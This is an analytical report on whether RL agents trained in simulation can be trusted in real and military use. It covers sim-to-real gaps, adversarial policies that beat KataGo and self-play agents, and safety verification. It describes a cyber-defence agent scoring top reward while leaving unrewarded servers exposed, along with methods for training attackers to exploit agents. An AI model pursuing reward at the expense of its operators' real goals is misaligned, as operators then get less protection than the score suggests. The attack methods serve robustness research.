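Neither critics nor supporters of early fielding treat a win in a simulator as sufficient evidence for use in war, and their approaches overlap. RAND advises starting with narrow applications, and the US Air Force similarly plans to field a basic version of its uncrewed aircraft first. CSIS wants to test AI as if it were a junior staff officer, which is close to Javorsek's proposal to train agents like pilots. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use, and the Air Force's testers at Eglin also keep a person in charge of each simulated shot.

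No experiment could settle the moral objection to delegating force. The other disagreements depend largely on facts:

| Disputed question | What supporters of early fielding expect | What critics expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does success in simulation carry over to the real task? | Mostly, if developers keep correcting the simulator with real data | Often not, and the score won't show where it fails |
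| Can strong agents withstand opponents who look for weaknesses? | Yes, with frequent retraining | No; opponents will find new flaws that the whole fleet shares |
| Can proof or testing show what a policy will do in untested situations? | Well enough, if tests get harder in stages | Not yet for large networks |
| Can a simpler protective system catch the agent's mistakes in time? | Yes, for the most dangerous ones | Only the kinds its designers foresaw |
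| Can certifying authorities judge a learned agent? | Yes, for a limited use with the remaining risk stated | Not while its decisions are opaque |
| Will operators trust the agent to the right degree? | Yes, after enough practice | Confidence may grow faster than reliability |
| Can ordinary units maintain and retrain the agent? | Yes, with suppliers' help | Not without specialists and data they lack |
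| Would the agent strike fewer wrong targets than people do? | Eventually | Nobody has shown this, least of all for attacks on people |

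## Does success in simulation carry over to the real task?

Policies trained in simulation have raced drones against human champions, steered balloons through the stratosphere and controlled the plasma in a fusion experiment. In all three cases, engineers could measure how the simulator differed from reality, and they could tolerate failures. There is much less evidence that simulation results carry over in cyber defence, where most published agents have been run only in simulation, or in intensive care, which has no simulator that doctors would trust.

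The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish this loss, which they call the performance gap, from its cause, the difference between the simulated and real environments. For a policy π with expected return J, the performance gap is

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

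In the landing example, suppose again that descending from off to one side crashes the aircraft with probability 0.3, but the simulator uses 0.1.

| Policy | Return in the simulator | Real return | Performance gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |
| Cautious | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0 |

The error doesn't affect the cautious policy, which never descends from that position. But the simulator ranks the worse policy higher, so training would produce that one. A small gap isn't enough by itself either, because an agent that kept climbing forever would earn 0 in both worlds and have no gap.

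### Physics, observation and objective

A simulator can get the physics wrong. Most robot simulators treat parts as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and leave out the battery. When a real battery drains or has to supply a lot of power, its voltage drops and the motors produce less torque than they did in simulation. This matters most when a machine operates at the limit of its performance, as a racing drone does. Training can also amplify such errors, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong.

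An agent's observations in the real task can differ from those in simulation even if the simulated physics is right. A simulator can give the agent its exact position, as the AlphaDogfight simulator did, but a real drone has to estimate its position from a camera and motion sensors. At racing speed the images blur and the estimate drifts. Real measurements can also arrive late, and an enemy can falsify them.

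The third mismatch occurs when the reward leaves out something the user cares about. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to defend a simulated network, with a reward that ignored three important servers. Against an attacker that targeted those servers, the agent earned the highest reward of any agent tested, but the servers suffered about as much damage as under an agent that only watched. The researchers had left the servers out on purpose, so the result illustrates reward misspecification but doesn't show how common it is. A more realistic simulator wouldn't have helped, because the agent was doing what it was rewarded for.

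### Randomising, correcting and fine-tuning

Domain randomisation trains the agent in many slightly different simulators, in the hope that the real world will look like one more of them. It works as follows:

1. Engineers estimate each physical quantity, such as drag or motor strength.
2. They choose a range around each estimate, for example 30% either way.
3. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for each training run, without revealing them to the agent.
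4. The agent learns a single policy that does well on average across all the draws.

If the landing simulator drew the crash probability from a range of 0.1 to 0.3, the bold policy would average 0.828 and the cautious one 0.859, so training would now favour the cautious policy. With a range of 0.05 to 0.15, training would still favour the bold one. Randomisation therefore depends on engineers choosing a range that reflects the real world. A wide range also has a drawback, because the policy has to allow for conditions it may never meet.

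A correction model uses real data to repair the simulator. The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a first policy in an ordinary simulator, then flew it on the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. Three runs gave them about 50 seconds of flight. From these they fitted two models of what the simulator had got wrong:

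- One predicted errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation. These errors were partly random, so the model produced a range of plausible errors.
- The other predicted the difference between real and simulated acceleration. This was mostly repeatable, so the model averaged the five most similar moments in the recorded data.

The team added both models to the simulator and continued training there. In races the drone used only its own sensors.

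Fine-tuning on hardware means continuing to train on the real machine. This can correct errors that nobody thought to model, but the agent has to make its mistakes on real equipment. It also takes a lot of experience. Swift's additional training took 20 million steps, which would take about 56 hours of real flight at 100 steps a second. Swift instead used 50 seconds of real flight to improve the simulator.

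### Racing drones

In 2022, Swift raced a drone against three human champions on a track with seven gates, where each pilot had practised for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. This record was excellent for racing, but collisions on almost a third of flights would be unacceptable for a crewed aircraft.

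Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives, including a policy trained with domain randomisation. When they made the physics more realistic or added sensor errors, none of the alternatives finished a lap. Only Swift's policy had learned from real data, however. The alternatives did better when the team gave them the same data on sensor errors, but Swift was still the only one that reliably finished.

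Later results suggest randomisation can work much better than this. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone had one camera, and the organisers allowed no external tracking, so the team couldn't collect the kind of data Swift had needed. The team varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or more in training. The resulting network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

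The team also had to correct the drone's observations. The camera had a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after crashes and repairs. The engineers would then fly a slower, safer policy around the track, compare the gates' positions in the images with their expected positions, and adjust the assumed camera angle until the two matched.

The drone beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout and reached 100 km/h. Its best knockout time was 16.59 seconds, while the best human time was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster. But the published results give no finishing time for any of the three pilots in the races they lost to it, or for the drone in the final, so the knockout is weaker evidence of how reliably either side could finish.

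Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation predicted real lap times well but crash rates less well, because the simulator didn't reproduce the vision errors that sometimes caused crashes. This is a serious limitation for high-stakes use, where crash rates matter more than lap times. Their most reliable policy completed about 38 of 43 real flights. Most of the failures came from hardware or development problems, which the simulated crash rate also left out.

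In *On Your Own* (2025), which tested drone racing in arenas without external sensors, the best human lap (5.04 seconds) was faster than the best autonomous lap (5.60 seconds). In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a drone learned to turn camera images, simplified to show only the gates, into motor commands, and flew an inverted loop on a real track. According to the paper's introduction, no such method had yet combined full transfer from simulation, on-board computing and champion-level flight.

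### Balloons and plasma

Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons. A balloon could control only its height, so to stay near its users it had to find a height where the wind blew the right way. Forecasts were unreliable, and the balloon could measure wind only where it was. The developers trained an agent for tens of millions of simulated hours. According to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020), they added random noise to the wind data, a form of domain randomisation.

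In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020) reports two flight tests of a learned balloon controller against Loon's older one. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build the older controller. In July 2019, the learned controller kept its balloon closer to a target in Peru than the older controller kept a second, nearby balloon. The next test lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours over the Pacific, in a place where the older controller was known to do very well. The learned controller kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more of the time and used less power.

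Loon then put the agent into normal operation, inside a layer of safety software. It was one of the few deployed RL systems that controlled a real aircraft. It's a strong example of transfer, though not of high-stakes use, because a balloon that drifted out of range usually meant worse internet service. Loon closed in 2021, so no one could observe how the agent would perform over many years.

Fusion experiments are faster and leave less room for error. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second at TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policy ran on the real machine without further training.

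The team prepared for all three mismatches. They added delays, noise and voltage offsets to the simulated equipment, and varied the plasma properties they couldn't control in an experiment. They ended a training episode whenever the plasma entered conditions where they knew the simulator was poor, which taught the policy to stay where it was accurate. They also wrote the machine's operating limits into the training, so the policy would not achieve the right plasma shape by overloading a coil.

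In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape. The team had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm acceptable. These are good results, but the experiment lasted about a second, and a conventional controller created the plasma before handing over to the policy. A control failure at a research machine usually ruins one experiment, but in a power plant it could damage the reactor.

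Researchers have since moved on to problems that are harder to simulate. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses a disturbance that can make the plasma collapse. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) is about how to shut a plasma down safely. The researchers learned a model of the plasma's behaviour and made predictions before running the experiments, which is a stricter test of a simulator than adjusting it afterwards to fit the results.

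### Military simulators

The drone, balloon and tokamak teams all had measurements that could expose errors in their simulators, and all could try again after a failure. Military developers often lack such measurements, the chance to try again, or both. Van Oijen and Toubman (2021), in *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, asked why military demonstrations of RL so rarely reached operations. They largely blamed the habit of building a new simulated world for each project, because a policy trained in one world didn't transfer easily to another. Existing military simulators were often too slow for RL, and some became less accurate when run faster than real time.

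More computing power has since made speed less of a problem, as Saab's new facility shows, but it doesn't supply missing data. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis on military AI, still lists the lack of realistic simulators and operational data as an obstacle to transferring RL policies to real use.

Air combat falls in between. Engineers can measure how a fighter responds to its controls, and the X-62A and Gripen flights show that learned policies can handle the real aircraft. It is harder to measure how an enemy's radar, missiles and pilots will behave in a war. A simulator could therefore be accurate enough to teach an agent to fly but not to show whether it would win. Centaur's even score in the Gripen is encouraging evidence about transfer, but the human opponent was flying in a planned test.

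### Cyber defence

Real computer networks are hard to simulate accurately because they change constantly, attackers hide, and defenders see only part of what is happening. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, covers 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep RL to cyber security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers clearly affected | Papers partly affected |
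| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy convergence | Training may have stopped before the policy settled | 28 | 19 |
| Hyperparameter reporting | Training settings are missing | 21 | 24 |
| Variance analysis | Results may come from one lucky run | 38 | 6 |
| Partial observability | The method ignores hidden information | 20 | 20 |
| MDP specification | The states, actions, rewards or transitions are unclear | 4 | 35 |
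| Non-stationarity | Attackers or networks change, but training doesn't allow for it | 23 | 13 |
| Gain attribution | The credit may belong to the set-up rather than the policy | 15 | 18 |
| Application motivation | The case for RL over simpler methods is weak | 8 | 21 |
| Environment complexity | The test environment is too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Modelling correctness | The MDP doesn't match the security task | 17 | 6 |
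| Underlying assumptions | The method needs something unavailable in real use | 10 | 9 |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8, and about half of those were partial. The reviewers selected papers from leading venues or with many citations, so the pitfalls occur in prominent work. Some pitfalls concern reporting, and an agent can work well even if its developers don't publish the training settings. The most worrying figures for transfer are that 61% of papers didn't fully deal with hidden information, 55% didn't fully deal with change, and 41% used environments that were at least partly too simple.

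The review's experiments show how much such choices can matter. In one, an agent looked for places where a website would let an attacker insert database commands. It found 88.5% of the vulnerabilities when the sites didn't filter their inputs, but only 41.1% when they did. A second agent, trained only on unfiltered sites, did just as well on those sites but found only 29.8% of the vulnerabilities on filtered ones. Testing only on unfiltered sites would therefore have missed the difference between the two agents.

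Another experiment used MiniCAGE, a simulated company network in which 0 is the best possible score. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2, but the same defender scored −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers don't take turns, so this agent had learned to depend on a rule that exists only in the simulator. A defender trained to move second dropped much less when the order changed, from −15.8 to −21.0.

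Changing the attacker's route also lowered the defender's score. A defender trained against an attacker that went straight for the main server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that wandered through the network. Training against both improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. Both attackers followed fixed scripts, and neither looked for weaknesses in the defender.

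The results were less clear for an agent that tested websites for another kind of flaw. Its original design gave it the same description of several different situations. When McFadden and colleagues changed the design to distinguish them, the share of vulnerabilities the agent found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. They call this a significant improvement, but the 95% confidence intervals, 59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%, overlap heavily. All of these experiments also compared one artificial environment with another, so they don't show how much performance an agent would lose on a company's live network.

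### Choosing what to reward

Developers of cyber-defence agents usually combine many rewards and penalties, such as for each compromised machine and each costly repair. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared this approach with simpler rewards. They first had to fix the scoring, because a standard simulator scores only the end of each time step and misses any machine that is compromised and restored within the step. They instead counted the highest number of compromised machines at any point in the step.

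In tests on networks of 2 to 50 machines, an average of 6.2 machines were compromised with a typical complex reward. A simple reward of +1 for each step with no compromised machines reduced the average to 2.7, and adding a penalty of −1 when every machine was compromised reduced it to 2.0. With the penalty alone, the average was 10.3. An agent that receives a signal only in a disaster learns less as disasters become rarer.

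On MiniCAGE the simple reward's advantage was much smaller, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for the standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02. Under the simple reward, the attacker disrupted the main server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard one, but gained high-level access to machines in that part of the network far less often. Bates and colleagues regard the simple reward's policy as better aligned with security goals, though an operator who cared mainly about keeping that server running could reasonably disagree. Bates and colleagues also point out that simple rewards work well here partly because each run starts with a clean network, so the agent earns rewards from the beginning.

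Adding the missing goal to the reward may not be enough either. Mujtaba and colleagues gave their agents a bonus for protecting the three servers that the original reward had ignored. On a network of 16 machines, the retrained agents chose protective actions about 91% of the time. On larger networks of up to 61 machines, that rate fell towards zero. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare or too small a part of the total reward for the agents to learn from.

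Their alternative leaves the trained policy alone and mixes it with a second policy that protects the servers:

π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_protective

An operator can raise α without retraining the agent when those servers matter more. With α at 1, the agent almost always chose protective actions at every network size, but it earned less of the original reward. A version that switched to the protective policy only after detecting an attack on the servers chose protective actions about half the time. It reacted one step late, a delay that is small in a simulator but could be large against a fast attacker.

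### Sepsis treatment without a simulator

No simulator can reliably predict how a particular patient with sepsis will respond to a dose of fluid or blood-pressure drug. Researchers can build a simulator from hospital records, but any gaps in the records become errors in the simulator. Trying untested doses on patients to train an agent would be unethical. Most research therefore uses off-policy evaluation, which uses records of doctors' decisions to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

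The basic method gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. For a patient with 20 treatment decisions, the importance weight is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ), for t = 1 to 20

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose aₜ for a patient in state sₜ, and b is the probability that the doctors would. Multiplying each patient's outcome by w and averaging over all patients gives an estimate of the new policy's value. The estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right and the doctors had some chance of giving any dose the policy might choose.

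The estimate's high variance is a problem. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. The chance that a record matches the policy at all 20 steps is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of 1/0.5²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other record gets 0. With 17,000 records, there is a 98% chance that none of them matches. If one does, the estimate depends entirely on whether that patient lived.

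Researchers often divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within a sensible range but doesn't add matching records. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of records would match, or some 2,000 patients. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for policies close to current practice, although RL is promising in medicine because it might find quite different ones.

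The best-known dispute concerns the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 from a separate database. Every four hours it recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. They estimated that its policy would do better than the doctors', and patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommended had the lowest death rate.

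Better survival among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is weaker evidence for the policy than it appears. Doctors give large drug doses to the sickest patients, so even a policy that always recommended small doses would tend to match the treatment of the patients most likely to survive. Adjusting for how sick patients were helps only if the records contain what the doctors saw. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warned about this problem and about how few records inform such estimates. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment.

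Later studies have addressed narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou and colleagues used RL to learn when to add vasopressin as a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment followed the learned rule were less likely to die, even after adjustment for other differences. A single decision about one drug is much easier to evaluate than 20 decisions about two treatments, so this evidence is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. But it still comes from records, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for starting the drug when they did, which could explain the lower death rate. A randomised trial could rule out that explanation, with doctors reviewing each recommendation before a patient received the drug.

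## Do strong agents withstand opponents who look for their weaknesses?

A real enemy can study an agent and search for a strategy that beats it, unlike the scripted attackers in the cyber-defence experiments. Researchers have done this to agents trained by self-play in simulated wrestling and Go, and have often beaten them with opponents that are bad at the game.

### Average skill and worst-case loss

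An agent's win rate is an average over the opponents it has met. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures the worst case instead. For a policy π it is

exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the expected score of π against an opponent's policy σ, and v is the value of the game, the highest average score that a policy can guarantee against every opponent. The best response to π is the σ that minimizes u(π, σ).

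In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so the player loses 0.1 per game on average. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.1 per game. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

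A tournament can rank an exploitable player above an unexploitable one. Suppose the other entrants in a rock-paper-scissors tournament play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. A player who always chooses rock gains an average of 0.4 points per game against them, while the unexploitable player, who chooses each move at random with equal probability, averages zero. But an opponent who notices the pattern can play paper every time, and the rock player then loses one point per game, the largest loss possible.

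Xu and colleagues describe robust RL as training for the worst case directly:

max_π min_U J(π, U)

where U is whatever the agent can't control, such as an opponent or a fault. Solving this exactly is intractable in general. An idealised form of self-play does converge on an unexploitable policy, but real training stops far short of that.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the program, and the amount it wins is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Even if that opponent wins nothing, a better one might still beat the program.

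### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that controlled simulated robots in one-on-one games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Other researchers had trained these agents by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one agent, the victim, and trained an adversarial policy, an opponent rewarded only for beating the victim. Because the frozen victim is a fixed part of the attacker's environment, the attack becomes an ordinary RL problem. The attacker couldn't look inside the victim's network or tamper with its sensors. Training the attacker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

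In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial policy stopped it in 86%. The adversarial policy never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attack depended on the runner seeing the adversarial policy's position. When that position was hidden, the runner won 99% of games, even though hiding the ordinary blocker's position made the runner do worse. Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the attack's success, since opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of these games.

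The attack worked less well in other games. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel instead. One victim toppled over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than against ordinary opponents. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can manipulate only 15 of the values the victim observes, compared with 24 for humanoids. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall.

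Training the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first one had initially, this time by tripping the runner.

None of these victim agents performed as well as a person would at the same task, so the attacks might have worked only because the agents were weak.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

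Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ruled that out by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained the attacker as follows:

1. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more deeply.

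The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped the attack completely.

The team then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, and this attacker found a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

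KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. If both sides play black equally often, KataGo's exploitability is 0.95 or more, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. At 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

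This attacker loses to amateurs. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it never had to learn to play well, and its strategy fails against anyone who can see that a ring is in danger. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. A rating that gives each player a single number can't represent this loop.

People can use the flaw too. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose.

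### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own, after more training on ring positions. The second was to train an attacker, train KataGo to beat it, and repeat this for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They hoped that a transformer would judge large rings better.

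| Defence | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of new attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 81% at 512 positions and 4% at 4,096; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 positions | 78% at 65,536 positions |

All three defences did well against earlier attackers but failed against new ones. The attacker that won 81% of games had used less than 5% as much computing power as its victim. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions by exploiting a flaw unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's developers added examples of the new attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, another ring attack was winning 56% of games at 65,536 positions.

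The repairs made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 positions. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes less computing power than finding a new one, but the attacker can always respond to the latest repair.

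Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because the transformer failed as well. Rings are rare when a program plays only against itself, so it gets little practice at judging them. People found the new ring attacks much alike and about equally easy to counter, but KataGo didn't apply what it had learned from one to the next.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The test games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original attacker succeeded in 70.4% of games against an ordinary network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network is better at judging rings, but the attacker had not trained against it, and earlier defences had also done well on that easier test.

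KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions continuing work on particular blind spots through 2025, and the program has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in average play, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which also played at the level of top humans, still lost 78% of games to its attacker.

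The same pattern appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied tasks with several parties, in which the attacker controls neutral agents instead of the victim's opponent. Retraining the victim protected it only if its developers knew how many attackers to expect, and failed when the attackers were retrained and their number changed. A defence against tampered observations didn't help, because the attackers affected what the victim saw only through their own actions.

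### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

If self-play is the cause, a natural remedy is to train against opponents that look for weaknesses. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, trained this way. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat every other agent in the league.
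- Three main exploiters learned to beat the current main agents, even with strategies that would fail against anyone else.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

The league also kept frozen copies of these agents as opponents, and had almost 900 by the end. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached its time limit, the league reset it to its starting point, a model trained to imitate human play. It then started training to find a weakness again.

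Main agents played half their games against frozen copies, and most often faced the ones they found hardest to beat. The chance of facing a given copy was proportional to (1 − w)ᵏ, where w is the main agent's win rate against it and k sets how strongly to favour difficult opponents. With k = 2, an agent that beat three copies 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would face them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An agent trained for its average win rate could ignore a rare strategy that beats it, but under this rule it would keep facing that strategy until it learned to beat it.

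In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. On the usual scale, a 284-point lead means winning about 84% of games. In the full training run, each of the twelve agents trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. Three-quarters of this computing power went to exploiters that nobody intended to use afterwards. The exploiters also learned by the same method and from the same human games as the main agents, so they could miss weaknesses that a different kind of opponent would find.

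AlphaStar earned its high ranking while playing anonymously, so people couldn't study it, and the ranking doesn't show that league training worked against determined opponents. The team cut one round of games short when AlphaStar lost its anonymity. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. OpenAI Five's public games were closer to such a test, and some teams beat it.

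Other methods aim for an unexploitable policy from the start. Wang and colleagues cite one method that has beaten professional poker players and another that can handle the board game Stratego, which has far more possible games than Go. Unlike air combat, both games have fixed, known rules.

### What an enemy could find out

These attackers all trained under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues' attacker could query KataGo's network about any position and play as many games as it needed against a fixed copy. Gleave and colleagues' attacker could observe only its victim's behaviour, but it trained for 20 million steps. At the AlphaDogfight Trials' 50 steps per second, that is equivalent to more than 1,300 full-length fights. An air force is unlikely to get that many real fights against one enemy policy, and it could lose an aircraft in each failed attempt.

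Exploiting the weakness would also be risky for the enemy. A pilot who flew the way the Go attacker plays would be easy for a competent human to beat, so the enemy would need to know which aircraft the vulnerable policy was flying.

Most of these obstacles would disappear if the enemy got a copy of the policy, through theft, from a crashed aircraft or from another customer. It could then train an attacker in its own simulator, although the resulting trick would still have to work in real flight. Without a copy, it could train a similar agent and hope that both had the same flaw. Evidence from Go on whether this would work is mixed. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who understood the trick did much better, using it to beat both programs and several others.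 A flaw that people can understand is especially dangerous because pilots could learn to exploit it from recordings of earlier fights.

Cyber defence is closer to Go, because an attacker can buy a commercial defensive agent and practise against it on a private network for months. Failed attempts there do the attacker almost no harm, and nobody else sees them. The attack still has to work on a customer's network, which will differ from the private one, but the attacker can try it on many customers.

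### One flaw across a fleet

Suppose a new trick has a 5% chance of working on any given human pilot, independently of the others. Against 100 pilots, it would work about five times, and almost never more than a dozen. If one policy flies all 100 aircraft and the trick has a 5% chance of working on that policy, it will probably fail against every aircraft, but there is a 5% chance that it works against all of them. The average loss is the same, but only the shared policy puts the whole fleet at risk. In practice the difference would be smaller, because pilots who train together share some habits.

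Using several policies would reduce the risk only if they had different flaws. Go programs from separate developers shared the ring flaw, and changing the type of network didn't remove it. An air force might need policies trained by different methods, or a mix of learned policies and hand-written rules, and would have to collect safety evidence for each.

Supporters of early fielding expect frequent retraining to keep agents ahead of the enemy. The Go results give them some support, since known attacks were easy to repair and new ones became harder to find. But new attackers kept succeeding, which supports the critics. Retraining also conflicts with standard practice for safety-critical systems, which, as Gleave and colleagues note, is to validate a model and then freeze it. However, freezing a policy gives the enemy a fixed system to attack.

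A buyer can look for weaknesses before the enemy does by training attackers against its own agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. Neither method can show that no weaknesses remain. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its trouble with rings.

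## Can a learned policy be shown to be safe by proof or by testing?

If a search finds no weakness in an agent, a better search might still find one, whereas a mathematical proof would rule it out. Researchers can now prove simple properties of small networks within minutes, but mostly for one decision at a time, and only when someone can write the property as a formula. Testing can cover a complete aircraft doing its real job, but showing that a catastrophic failure is very rare would take more flight time than any air force could accumulate.

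### Proving a property of one decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the basic problem using a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the property if

f(x) is in Y for some x in X

and satisfies it otherwise. For the landing agent, X might be every sensor reading the aircraft could get when it is low and off to one side, and Y the command to descend. A test tries some of the readings in X, while a proof covers all of them.

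Most networks in this research are built from rectified linear units. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to show the difficulty:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the output must never exceed 1.5. This function is the distance between the two inputs, so its maximum is 1 and the property holds. A program has to work that out from the network.

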